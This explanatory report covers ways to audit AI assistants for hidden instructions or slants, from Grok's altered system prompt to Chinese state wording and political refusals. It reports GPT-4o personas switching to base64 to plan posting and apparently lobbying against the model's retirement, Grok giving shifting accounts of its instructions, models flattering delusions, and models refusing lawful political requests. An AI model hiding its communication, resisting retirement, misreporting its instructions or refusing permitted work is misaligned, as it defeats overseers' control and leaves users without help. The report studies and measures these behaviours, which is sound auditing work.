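Several commenters wondered whether a seed carries much information or simply triggers something the model could already do. Researchers could test this by rewriting a seed to describe an awakened AI without mentioning spirals, flames or anything else from the vocabulary. If the assistant still produced those words, they must have come from the model; otherwise, the original seed had probably supplied them.

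The order of events can also be informative. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) traced six popular themes, including AI consciousness and a religion called Crustafarianism, on Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. The researchers used keyword searches to find the first post on each theme, then checked whether its author posted at irregular intervals, which they took as a sign of human involvement. They also compared how common each theme was before and after a site shutdown. They used a separate category for themes that the platform's instruction file had suggested.

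To apply this approach to spirals, an investigator would find the first use of "Flamebearer," then check whether a person or an assistant wrote it and whether later users had seen it. If the word came from a hidden policy instead, it should appear first in the system prompt or training material, and then in the chats of many people who had never visited a spiral forum.

Changes in the vocabulary over time could also help identify the source. *Persona Parasitology* (2026) treats spiral texts as parasites that compete to spread, and predicts that distinct strains should emerge by late 2026, some suited to long private relationships and others to posting online. It also predicts that symbols such as spirals should drift or be replaced, since they matter less to a persona's survival than its requests for continuity. If the personas still looked alike by then, that would be evidence against strong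 competition between copied texts, but it would not prove that the model was the source, because groups of people can keep the same symbols for centuries.

Tests by outsiders also need to reproduce what users saw. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 56 conversations of 20 turns each, using both the chat app and the API. GPT-5 reinforced delusions less but still rarely challenged the user. Results differed between the app and the API, and also between dates for what was supposedly the same model. Failing to reproduce the spirals through the API would therefore not show that ChatGPT never produced them in the app.

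### What the wording alone would suggest

OpenAI's reward for playful writing caused ChatGPT's mentions of goblins to jump after a new release, cluster among users with one setting, and then increase among everyone else. If ChatGPT had been mentioning a particular brand of running shoes instead, the same pattern would have looked very much like covert advertising.

Finding the reward wouldn't show whether the tilt was intentional. A reward designed to secretly promote shoes could give higher scores to answers that mentioned them, just as the Nerdy reward did with goblins. Investigators would also need evidence of what the designers intended, such as written plans or interviews. OpenAI's statement that it favored the creatures unknowingly is easy to believe because the company had nothing to gain from goblins. A similar statement about shoes would be much less credible if a shoe company had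 paid OpenAI.

The spirals would have looked even more like a campaign. Methods for finding coordinated accounts give more weight to rare shared features, and few people use alchemical triangles. Some posts also contained recruitment plans. In one exchange, the personas switched to base64, a text encoding most people can't read at a glance, and discussed how often to post on each social network.

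When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, users campaigned to bring it back, and an OpenAI employee noted that GPT-4o had clearly written many of the messages sent to him. Lopez thinks it more likely that the pattern spread mostly without anyone intending it, but takes seriously the possibility that the model had devised a plan of its own. An observer might also have concluded that OpenAI had taught its product to recruit defenders, since the company appeared to have a commercial motive.

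An investigator who called these accounts coordinated would have been partly right, since people were openly giving each other prompts to paste, but would have been wrong to assume that whoever controlled the assistant had written the script.

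## Grok's altered instructions and tests that detect such changes

Unlike ChatGPT's goblins, which nobody had asked for, the remarks about South Africa that xAI's chatbot Grok began making in May 2025 came from a deliberate instruction. Within two days, xAI admitted that a person had altered the system prompt. The change was so clumsy that users noticed it without any statistics. A more careful change would be much harder to see, but researchers have developed tests that might detect it.

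### What people saw on X

People on X, Elon Musk's social network, can tag Grok in a post and get a public reply. On May 14, many of those replies turned to claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which journalists, courts and human rights groups have widely disputed. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* mentions users who got such replies after asking about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show and asked "is this true?", and Grok replied with arguments about white farmers. The Daily Beast reported that NBC News reviewed several days of Grok's posts and found more than 20 such replies to unrelated questions.

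People noticed within hours, largely because the replies were public and anyone could read dozens of them together on Grok's reply page. The behavior also started suddenly and had nothing to do with the questions. Grok discussed South Africa even with people who asked about baseball. The Trump administration had just brought a small group of white South Africans to the United States as refugees, but that news could only explain why Grok might discuss the country more often with people who asked about it.

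Golbeck told the Associated Press that someone had clearly "hard-coded" the answers, because chatbots' outputs are typically random and Grok kept making nearly identical points. She was right about the instruction, but the repetition was weaker evidence for it than the irrelevance of the answers. Models without such an instruction also repeat themselves, as with the river metaphors about time, but they almost never bring up attacks on South African farms when someone shows them a dog.

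Golbeck also suspected that a mistake in the instruction made the response come up far more often than intended. If so, a working version would have produced the response only when people asked about South Africa, and it might have lasted much longer.

### What xAI admitted

According to xAI's statement, published by VentureBeat, someone made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14. The change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and bypassed the company's review of prompt changes. xAI promised to publish its prompts, tighten the review and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Grok stopped giving the response within a few hours and somebody deleted many of the replies, but xAI ignored reporters'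 questions for more than a day.

xAI admitted that an instruction had caused the replies, but didn't disclose who wrote it, why, what its wording was, or how it got past review. The altered prompt never became public, so *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) tested a way to detect such changes without it.

These gaps make it hard to say whose policy it was. The replies echoed views that Musk often expresses, but xAI called the change a violation of its "core values." In February, Grok had briefly censored sources that accused Musk and President Trump of spreading misinformation, and an xAI co-founder blamed an employee for that change too. If both accounts are true, neither change was company policy, but a single employee was able to change the bot's instructions for every user. The replies would look the same whether the company or an employee had decided on the change.

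Grok's answers about its instructions are not good evidence of what the prompt contained, because a model may guess at its instructions or repeat what it finds online. Its answers also changed. When Fortune's reporters asked, Grok attributed its behavior to an instruction from "my creators at xAI" (Nolan and Smith, 2025, *Elon Musk's AI says it was 'instructed by my creators at xAI'*). By Thursday morning, its answer to CNBC was that nobody had programmed it to promote such claims (NBC DFW, 2025). After xAI's statement, its answer was that a rogue employee was responsible.

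### Grok's answers under later prompts

Once xAI had published some of Grok's system prompts, outsiders could test how they affected its answers. The New York Times asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, through its API, the interface for software developers. The reporters ran the questions with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. If the underlying model stayed the same, consistent differences between the answers must have come from the prompts.

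The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how Grok's answer changed when asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With the prompt from May 16, Grok declined to choose. In June, Musk complained that the public version was "parroting legacy media" on the subject and promised to fix it. With a prompt from July 6 that called for "politically incorrect" answers, Grok associated the left with more violent incidents.

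By July 11, the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mainly those about government and the economy. Answers to about a third moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to FlowingData (2025). A single average would have hidden much of these shifts. The Times also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these prompts, and its answers were much more neutral.

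Musk's own posts also provide good evidence of intent in this case. When Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, Musk said he would "fix that by morning." Grok's new answer was low fertility rates, a favorite concern of his (WUSF, 2025). Such evidence will be rare when people want to tilt an assistant secretly, because few of them will announce it publicly first.

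The experiment could cover only the prompts that xAI had published. In July, Grok called itself "MechaHitler" (Michigan Public, *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'*, 2025), and xAI blamed a code update. Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that one line xAI quoted from the faulty prompt doesn't appear in the prompt history it had published.

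### A test for quieter changes

Kröger and Barkett adapted a method called Prompt Detective to try to detect a changed prompt from the answers alone. Levin and colleagues had designed the method to check whether someone has copied a company's system prompt.

The auditor first needs a fixed set of questions. Kröger and Barkett had GPT-4o write five questions for each experiment, such as what role government should play in addressing economic inequality. The questions were broad enough to reveal a general outlook. The auditor asks each question several times, saves the answers and does the same again later. The auditor then turns the answers into embeddings, averages them for each period and calculates the cosine similarity of the two averages.

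The averages will always differ a little, because a model rarely gives the same answer twice. A permutation test shows whether they differ by more than chance would explain. If nothing has changed, the labels "old" and "new" are interchangeable. So the auditor mixes the old and new answers to each question, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates the similarity. After many such shuffles, the p-value is the share in which the similarity was at least as low as that between the actual old and new answers. Kröger and Barkett counted a p-value below 0.05 as a change.

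Take an invented question about emergencies that the auditor asks four times in each period. Suppose that every answer stresses either freedom, with the embedding (1, 0), or safety, with the embedding (0, 1). Three of the four old answers stress freedom, but only one of the new answers does. The averages are (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), and their similarity is

(0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75) ÷ (0.75² + 0.25²) = 0.6

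This looks like a reversal. But there are 70 ways to deal eight answers into two groups of four, and 34 of them give a similarity of 0.6 or less, so the p-value is 34 ÷ 70 ≈ 0.49. The table shows how it falls if the change is complete or if the same pattern appears in all five questions:

| Questions | Old answers stressing freedom | New answers stressing freedom | Similarity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
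| One | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0.6 | 0.49 |
| One | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Five | 3 of 4 on each | 1 of 4 on each | 0.6 | 0.006 |

The first and last rows have the same similarity, but the evidence is much stronger in the last. An auditor can therefore conclude little from a low similarity without knowing how far apart the averages would fall by chance.

### How well it worked

Kröger and Barkett tested the method on changes they made themselves. In one experiment, they added a religious identity to a short neutral prompt. In another, they added sympathy for a conspiracy theory, told the model not to state it openly, and asked only general political questions, never about the theory. In a third, they edited Grok 4's real system prompt by hand to favor a conservative Christian worldview. Each experiment included controls in which both sets of answers came from the same prompt.

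| Change to the prompt | Model | Changes detected | False alarms in controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religious identity | GPT-4o mini | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious identity | GPT-4o | 73 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Religious identity | Claude Sonnet 4 | 76 of 77 | 1 of 23 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o mini | 62 of 62 | 0 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | GPT-4o | 62 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
| Conspiracy theory | Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 of 62 | 1 of 38 |
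| Edited Grok 4 prompt | Grok 4 | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

The results for conspiracy theories are the most encouraging because the questions were unrelated to the hidden belief and the models were instructed to conceal it. But some of the added sentences also included instructions to respond "delicately" or in "refined, subtle tones," so the test may have detected the change of tone instead of the belief. A control prompt with the same tone instructions but without the belief would have made the comparison fairer.

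The test's perfect score on Grok is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. All 37 detections involve the same edited prompt, so they show only that the test reliably finds one particular change. That change was not subtle, since it mentioned "biblical values," limited government and traditional morality, among other things. Thirteen controls are also too few to establish a low rate of false alarms, since a test with a 5% false alarm rate would give none in 13 tries about half the time (0.95¹³ ≈ 0.51).

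Like any comparison with earlier answers, this test uses those answers as the baseline, even if they were biased. In the Grok experiment, the "neutral" prompt was the one xAI had deployed, which told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that users had already accused Grok of such a tilt over that instruction. An auditor who began collecting answers after xAI added the instruction would have included the suspected tilt in the baseline.

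### When a blank space sets off the alarm

In all of Kröger and Barkett's controls, the two prompts were identical. Companies constantly make harmless edits to their prompts, and the study doesn't show how often these would set off an alarm. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge the problem, noting that Levin and colleagues could detect even typos in a prompt.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, measured the effect of small edits on tests with a related purpose. These tests check whether a company is really running the model it advertises, so they shouldn't react if only the prompt changes. The researchers took five small open models, left their weights alone and added one of three harmless system prompts. They then compared the answers with those the same model gave without a system prompt. The table shows how many of the five models each test wrongly reported as different:

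| Test and what it compares | A single blank space | "You are a helpful assistant." | A longer customer service prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| MET: the characters in the answers | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| RUT: how probable the model finds the answers | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Adapted LLMmap: embeddings of the answers | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| AgentProv: which tools the model chooses | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

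A blank space, which contains no instruction, changed MET's result on three models. The embedding-based test, which is the closest to Kröger and Barkett's method, performed better but still gave wrong results twice with the customer service prompt.

AgentProv, the researchers' own test, gives a model a task and several tools that would work equally well, such as three email services. Models have stable preferences among such tools, and short prompts rarely change them. This makes AgentProv a poor detector of hidden instructions by itself, but it could help interpret an alarm from another test. If the text of the answers has changed but the choice of tools hasn't, a new prompt is a more likely cause than a new model.

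Wang and colleagues saw this pattern when they tested nine open models run by outside companies. Five of the services counted more text in each request than the researchers had sent, which suggested that the companies were adding hidden prompts. MET reported a difference for all five, and AgentProv only for the one with the most added text. The companies don't disclose their setups, so nobody can confirm that they added prompts. The extra text may be harmless, and at three of the five services it was about one token (a word or part of one).

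### Most detected changes have ordinary causes

Continuous monitoring shows how often models change without an announcement. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token before choosing one, and some companies' APIs reveal the highest of these probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour and recorded the probabilities for the first token of each reply. They used a permutation test to look for shifts in these probabilities. Monitoring one service this way costs about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

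In a little over four months, the researchers found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year, including one in Grok 4. When they asked several companies about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. Because unexplained changes are this common, detecting one is only weak evidence of a hidden policy.

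A change that such a test detects may come from hardware. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that regularly asks a model the same questions and compares the embeddings of its answers. In December 2025 it detected a change at a company called Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

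Monitoring an API can also miss changes that users see. xAI offers Grok to developers without the reply bot's prompt, so a monitor connected to that API would probably have found nothing unusual on May 14.

Even a large change in a model's answers may have a harmless explanation. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* compared two rounds of tests on the same GPT-5 API service, using 14 conversations with a simulated user who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas. In mid-August 2025, shortly after GPT-5's launch, harmful behavior, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true, was about ten times as common as helpful behavior, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help. By early October, the ratio had reversed. GPT-4o's results were roughly the same in both rounds.

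The most likely explanation for this change is that OpenAI was responding to lawsuits and press reports about chatbots that encouraged delusions, though a political reversal of the same size would look like proof of interference. The service's name, gpt-5-chat-latest, also suggests that it was meant to follow whichever version ChatGPT was using at the time. But researchers could not tell from the name when the behavior had changed, and anyone relying on the August results in October would have been badly wrong.

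### Testing every week

An auditor who expects to catch a change has to keep testing, and each test is another chance of a false alarm. With a cutoff of 0.05 and one test a week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

The simplest remedy is a stricter cutoff. Using 0.05 divided by 52, or about 0.001, for each weekly test keeps the chance of any false alarm during the year to 5% or less. However, the auditor then needs more answers each week to detect the same change and has to decide in advance how many tests to run.

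Leshin and colleagues instead accumulate evidence over time using e-values. An e-value is a score that averages at most 1 if nothing has changed. In the simplest version, the auditor multiplies the scores from successive independent tests. If nothing has changed, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the monitoring lasts. Several weak signs can together raise the product enough to trigger an alarm, even if none would be convincing alone.

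The researchers tested the monitor on models they ran themselves. It found most changes at the next hourly check, including a switch to another model and a switch to less precise arithmetic. A slight reduction in the randomness of the model's word choice took 18 checks to detect. The researchers didn't alter the system prompt, so the trials don't show how quickly the monitor would find a political instruction there.

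### How many conversations it takes

Detecting a narrow instruction depends heavily on which conversations the auditors examine. Suppose that an assistant uses a certain phrase in 0.5% of its answers. A new instruction raises this to 50%, but only on one topic, which accounts for 1% of conversations. Across all conversations, the rate becomes

0.99 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 50% ≈ 0.995%

The instruction makes the phrase 100 times as common on its topic, but the overall rate only doubles. A standard formula estimates how many conversations the auditors need from each period, before and after the change:

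n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is the old rate and p₂ is the new one. The value 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With rates of 0.005 and 0.00995, n is about 4,700. If the auditors ask only about the right topic, the rates are 0.005 and 0.5, and n falls to about 8. The formula is rough for such small samples, so ten or slightly more would be safer. If none of ten old answers contained the phrase and five of ten new ones did, a permutation test would give a p-value of about 0.03.

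Pooled data requires almost 600 times as many conversations as data limited to the topic, not just the 100 times suggested by the topic's 1% share of conversations. Pooling makes the difference between the two rates 100 times smaller, and the formula divides by the square of that difference, which multiplies the required number by 10,000. The phrase is also rarer in the pooled data, so its count varies less by chance, which reduces the required number by a factor of about 17.

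Auditors rarely know in advance which topic to test, but they can try many. If they test 100 topics, a cutoff of 0.05 would produce about five false alarms, so they need a much stricter one. They would then need roughly 20 to 30 answers per topic in each period, or 2,000 to 3,000 per period across all topics. That is still fewer than 4,700, and after an alarm they would also know which topic to investigate.

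Outside audits have missed loyalties that appeared only in narrow circumstances. Those circumstances may include the user as well as the topic, so an assistant may answer the same question differently for different people. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* tested for this with scripted users who were identical except for the political identity they revealed in small talk. On abortion, Grok 3 adapted its answers to both liberal and conservative users, while Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. The average position stayed about the same between versions, so an auditor who tracked only the average would have missed the change.

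## Chinese state phrases and refusals in language models

Someone at xAI caused Grok's remarks about South Africa by changing its instructions, but political wording can also come from a government that doesn't own or run the assistant. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, uses official slogans such as "whole-process people's democracy" even when it writes in English, and American models can complete sentences from Chinese state media almost word for word.

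A government can order a developer to restrict a model's answers, which the developer does through filters, instructions or post-training. It can also publish so much text that models learn its wording in training. Only the order requires a decision by the people who control the assistant. China's rules are public, but companies rarely explain how they carry them out, so the policy an assistant follows can still be hidden.

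The table shows what each explanation predicts, in its simplest form, for four comparisons that researchers have made:

| Comparison | If a rule causes the pattern | If training text causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese and foreign developers | Only developers under the rule show it | Any model that learned from the text shows it |
| Chinese and English prompts | It is about equally strong in both | It is stronger in Chinese |
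| Sensitive and less sensitive topics | It is concentrated on sensitive topics | It is similar on both |
| Reasoning and final answer | The answer omits things the reasoning contains | Both omit the same things |

Most of these predictions turn out to be unreliable.

### Refusals by Chinese and American models

China's Interim Measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. They require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The questions covered events censored on social media, cases from Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked.

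BaiChuan refused 60.23% of the time when asked in Chinese, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models' rates ranged from 0% to 2.8%. Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. Such an answer might be deliberate suppression or an ordinary fabrication by a model that lacked information.

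To check whether Chinese models are simply less capable or more cautious in general, Pan and Xu looked separately at 30 of the questions, which concerned less sensitive matters such as regulations and top leaders. The difference between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these, so general caution or weakness can't explain most of the overall difference.

But this control doesn't show whether the cause is a rule or the training text. The researchers confirmed that the 30 topics were less sensitive by checking that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, returned information about them, so Chinese text about these topics is easy to find. A model trained only on what the censors left online would also do better on them, even if its developer had no rule to follow.

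The version of ChatGLM in the study came out before the Measures took effect, and it refused far less often than the three later Chinese models. This suggests that regulation may have increased refusals, but ChatGLM is only one model, and it came from an academic project, which may have made it more open anyway. Pan and Xu caution that their study doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. A developer's country affects its training text, customers and engineering as well as the laws it has to obey.

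### The same request in a different country

A better comparison keeps the model the same and changes only the country in the request. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, nonviolent political activity. They made three versions of each, set in China, in a foreign democracy and in a fictional place, changing only the names of the cities and the government. The table shows how often the models refused when asked in English:

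| Models | China | Foreign democracy | Fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

The Chinese model Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city. When the cities were Chinese, it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The requests were otherwise identical, so a general reluctance to discuss politics can't explain the difference.

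The Chinese models also refused requests to organize people more often than requests to express an opinion (59.7% versus 32.6%). This was true even when the requests supported the government (53.7% versus 23.6%). Earlier research on Chinese social media found that censors similarly tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that might bring people together.

That resemblance suggests a rule but does not prove one. If censors delete posts about organizing, a model trained on the remaining posts may learn that helping people organize is unusual. Liu and colleagues leave three explanations open: developers may make their models refuse too much for fear of penalties, ordinary safety training may have spread to political requests, or the training text may have caused the refusals.

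The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China, although no Chinese rule obviously applies to them. An auditor therefore learns little about the cause from finding only that a model treats China differently. The size of the difference, about 62 percentage points for the Chinese models and 23 for the American ones, is more informative.

### When a model deflects instead of refusing

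Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese with the four Chinese models. Deflections, such as directing the user to official channels or giving heavily qualified help, made up 23% of the answers to political requests, compared with 2% in English. The difference in refusal rates between requests about China and requests about foreign countries shrank from about 62 percentage points in English to about 20 in Chinese. Counting only refusals therefore makes the models look much less restrictive about China in Chinese. Counting deflections as failures to help accounts for some of this drop, but not all.

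Models also vary in how they avoid a subject. In *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026), people reviewed 128 Chinese-language answers from four models and found four strategies for avoiding the same sensitive prompts, so a search for one standard refusal would miss most of the avoidance.

A fluent answer that adopts the government's account is even harder to detect. In *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied nine open models that accept images as well as text. Some answers called a detention facility in Xinjiang a "vocational skills education and training center." Across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, refusals fell from 9.0% to 4.6%, while answers that favored the official account rose from 4.8% to 33.0%.

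A search for typical refusal words found 73% of the refusals but only 4.6% of the answers that adopted the official account. These rates are approximate, because a language model judged the answers and human experts often disagreed about what counted as favoring the government. The Qwen generations also differed in size and design, so the rise may not reflect a change of policy. But an auditor tracking only refusals would have reported that Qwen was becoming more open.

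### Comparing the reasoning with the answer

DeepSeek-R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and developers who use its API can read both. In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) compared the two to look for material that appears in the reasoning but not in the answer. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics from articles that Chinese authorities had suppressed and China Digital Times had archived. They also included 20 topics unrelated to China, such as the 2023 wildfires on Maui.

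Only 12 of the sensitive topics were blocked, with either an error message reading "Content Exists Risk" or an empty reply. On 72 others, about 11%, the reasoning contained words from the topic but the answer contained none of them. This never happened with the 20 unrelated topics. That alone is weak evidence, because even if the rate were 11% for unrelated topics too, there would be no cases among 20 about one time in ten (0.89²⁰ ≈ 0.10). But answers on unrelated topics also kept a larger share of the topic words overall, and a difference that large would rarely occur by chance.

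The missing words show that R1 avoided the subject, but not that it withheld information. Reasoning often begins by restating the question, so a topic word can appear there even if the model has no information about the event.

Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and compared V3's answers with R1's. R1's answers often lacked words that V3 used, such as "objective," "data" and "transparency." On broad social issues, R1 used "innovation" and "enhance" more often than V3 did. The researchers see this as a possible trace of propaganda because both words are among the 500 most common in the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. But words that common could appear in almost any article about public affairs. V3 may also have written differently because it was responding to R1's reasoning instead of a question.

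Even a clear difference between a model's reasoning and its answer would not distinguish between the two explanations. A developer following a rule could train a model to leave things out of its answers, but a model might also learn evasive answers from official prose. If a rule had affected the reasoning too, the comparison would not reveal that effect.

It is easier to tell whether a restriction lies in the model or in the service around it. The error messages suggest a filter outside the model. However, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which R1's censorship persisted across languages and passed to other models trained on its answers. That censorship must be in R1's weights, because a filter on DeepSeek's own service doesn't apply when the model runs on someone else's computer. But both political post-training and absorbed propaganda end up in the weights,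 so finding the censorship there doesn't show which of them caused it.

### State media in the training text

Waight and colleagues provide the best evidence that state wording can reach a model even when no rule requires it. They collected about 530,000 newspaper articles that the Chinese government had scripted and about 199,000 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They then searched for the same wording in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web pages for training language models.

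The researchers compared texts by the five-word sequences they share. If no sequence repeats within a text, the cosine similarity is

shared sequences ÷ √(sequences in the article × sequences on the web page)

A score of 0.2 or more counted as a match. A web page that reproduces an entire article can score only 0.2, because it also contains advertisements, menus and other articles. For example, if a page has 2,500 sequences, including all 100 from the article, the score is 100 ÷ √(100 × 2,500) = 0.2.

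More than 3.1 million pages matched state wording. That is 1.64% of the Chinese collection, and about 41 times the number of pages from Chinese Wikipedia. Among pages that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3.28% to 23.98%, depending on the leader or institution. Pages about soccer or the weather matched at about the overall rate, so state wording was concentrated in the political pages, where it could most affect political answers. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the copied wording.

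Companies don't publish their training data, so the researchers tested commercial models for signs that they had seen the same material. They chose 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were especially characteristic of state media, gave each model the first ten words of each phrase, and checked whether it produced nearly the same ending. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases. These models completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages no more often.

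These percentages show that an American assistant can reproduce a long state phrase because the phrase appeared many times in its training data. Finding such a phrase in two users' conversations would therefore be poor evidence that someone had told the assistant to use it. The percentages don't measure how much state media the models had memorized overall, because the researchers chose phrases that a model was likely to remember.

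A model can memorize a phrase without adopting its point of view. The experiment with Llama 2 tested whether training also changes the views a model expresses. Waight and colleagues trained separate copies of the model on scripted articles, unscripted news from state-controlled newspapers, and ordinary Chinese web pages. All three kinds of text made the model's answers more favorable to the Chinese government, but the scripted articles had the largest effect.

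The original model's answer to the Chinese question "Is China an autocracy?" was yes, and it was still yes after training on 64,000 ordinary web pages. After training on 64,000 scripted articles instead, the answer was that China is a democracy whose socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy." The researchers taught every version to answer questions using the same English examples, so a political rule in post-training could not explain the difference.

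The experiment shows that training text can be enough to cause a slant, but it probably doesn't show how large the effect is in commercial models. Llama 2's earlier training included little Chinese, and the state articles came last, when new material tends to have more influence. A company would normally mix such articles with far more text from other sources.

### Comparing answers in different languages

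If training text causes a slant, the slant should be strongest in the language of that text. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and in English. Nine research assistants compared the answers in translation, without knowing which language each question was asked in. On questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favorable 75.3% of the time. On other questions the figure was 52.8%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

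Chinese text might be more favorable to China for reasons unrelated to state media, such as ordinary patriotism. The researchers therefore looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language, because a country's own media probably supply much of the text in such a language. They asked four models from OpenAI and Anthropic about each country's government, leaders and institutions, in English and in the national language. The less free a country's press was, the more the national language tended to produce more favorable answers than English did. In the countries with the freest press, language made little difference or answers were slightly more favorable in English.

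This is hard to explain by a rule, because two American companies would have needed a reason to flatter many repressive governments, each mainly in its own language. Inherited wording explains it more simply, but the comparison shows only a correlation. Countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, and people there may praise the government online out of fear rather than by copying state media.

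The models in these studies are now old. Waight and colleagues ran their tests between November 2023 and February 2025, on models such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and early versions of Claude 3. Solomon Messing, a co-author, reports that the main results held when the team repeated the tests on models current at the paper's publication in 2026. Across 38 countries, the correlation between press freedom and favorable answers was −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. Every model was more favorable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English, and the newer models completed far more of the state phrases.

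DeepSeek V4 Pro was an exception because it was overwhelmingly favorable to China in both English and Chinese, ranking first in each language among the nine models Messing compared. A rule that applies in every language could explain this, but so could training on so much Chinese text that the slant carried over into English. In the experiment with Llama 2, Chinese articles affected answers in other languages too, though less strongly.

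Pan and Xu found that every model refused more often in Chinese than in English, but that language had much less effect on refusals than whether the developer was Chinese. Training text may therefore explain much of the difference in tone between languages without explaining why some Chinese models refuse a third or more of the questions.

### American models and repressive governments

American models also seem to treat repressive governments more gently in English. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) reports tests of ten models, eight of them American and two from DeepSeek. The Board reviews Meta's content decisions, and Meta funds it through an independent trust. It asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and governments in ten places. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against such criticism,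 while Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States do not.

The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% about the others. The Board sent every request in English from Australia, where such criticism is legal. Models other than DeepSeek also contributed to the difference. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30% of requests about restrictive places and none about the others, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59% and 16%, respectively. Grok 4 Fast refused no requests in either group, so large models don't inevitably behave this way.

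The models' explanations don't establish why they refused, and the Oversight Board warns that such explanations are unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes refused on the grounds that it didn't make protest flyers about any political leader, yet it produced all five flyers the Board requested about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy. It might have done so because of a policy of obeying local laws or because of text about Thailand in its training data.

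Taiwan is a useful test of whether the models were following local law. It has strong protections for free speech, but Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about it, compared with 7.5% for the other four permissive places. Obeying local law would not explain this difference. The model may have learned to treat Taiwan as a sensitive subject, or Anthropic may have trained it to be careful about disputed territories.

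The Oversight Board couldn't determine the cause but thinks training text, post-training and company policy may all contribute. Concern for users' safety is another possible cause, since a protest flyer can put someone in much greater danger in Saudi Arabia than in Chile. The tests provide no evidence that American companies made secret agreements with foreign governments, though someone who saw only the refusals might conclude that they had.

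### Before and after post-training

A more direct approach is to compare a base model, which has only learned to continue text, with the same model after post-training. If the base model already has a slant, post-training can't have created it.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) made this comparison for seven model families and concluded that geopolitical bias originates in post-training. Its results on language give more support to the other explanation. All seven base models became more favorable to China when the researchers switched from English to Chinese, by 0.06 to 0.81 points on the study's scale. If each had been equally likely to move either way, the chance of all seven moving toward China would be 1 in 128. After post-training, five of the seven still moved toward China.

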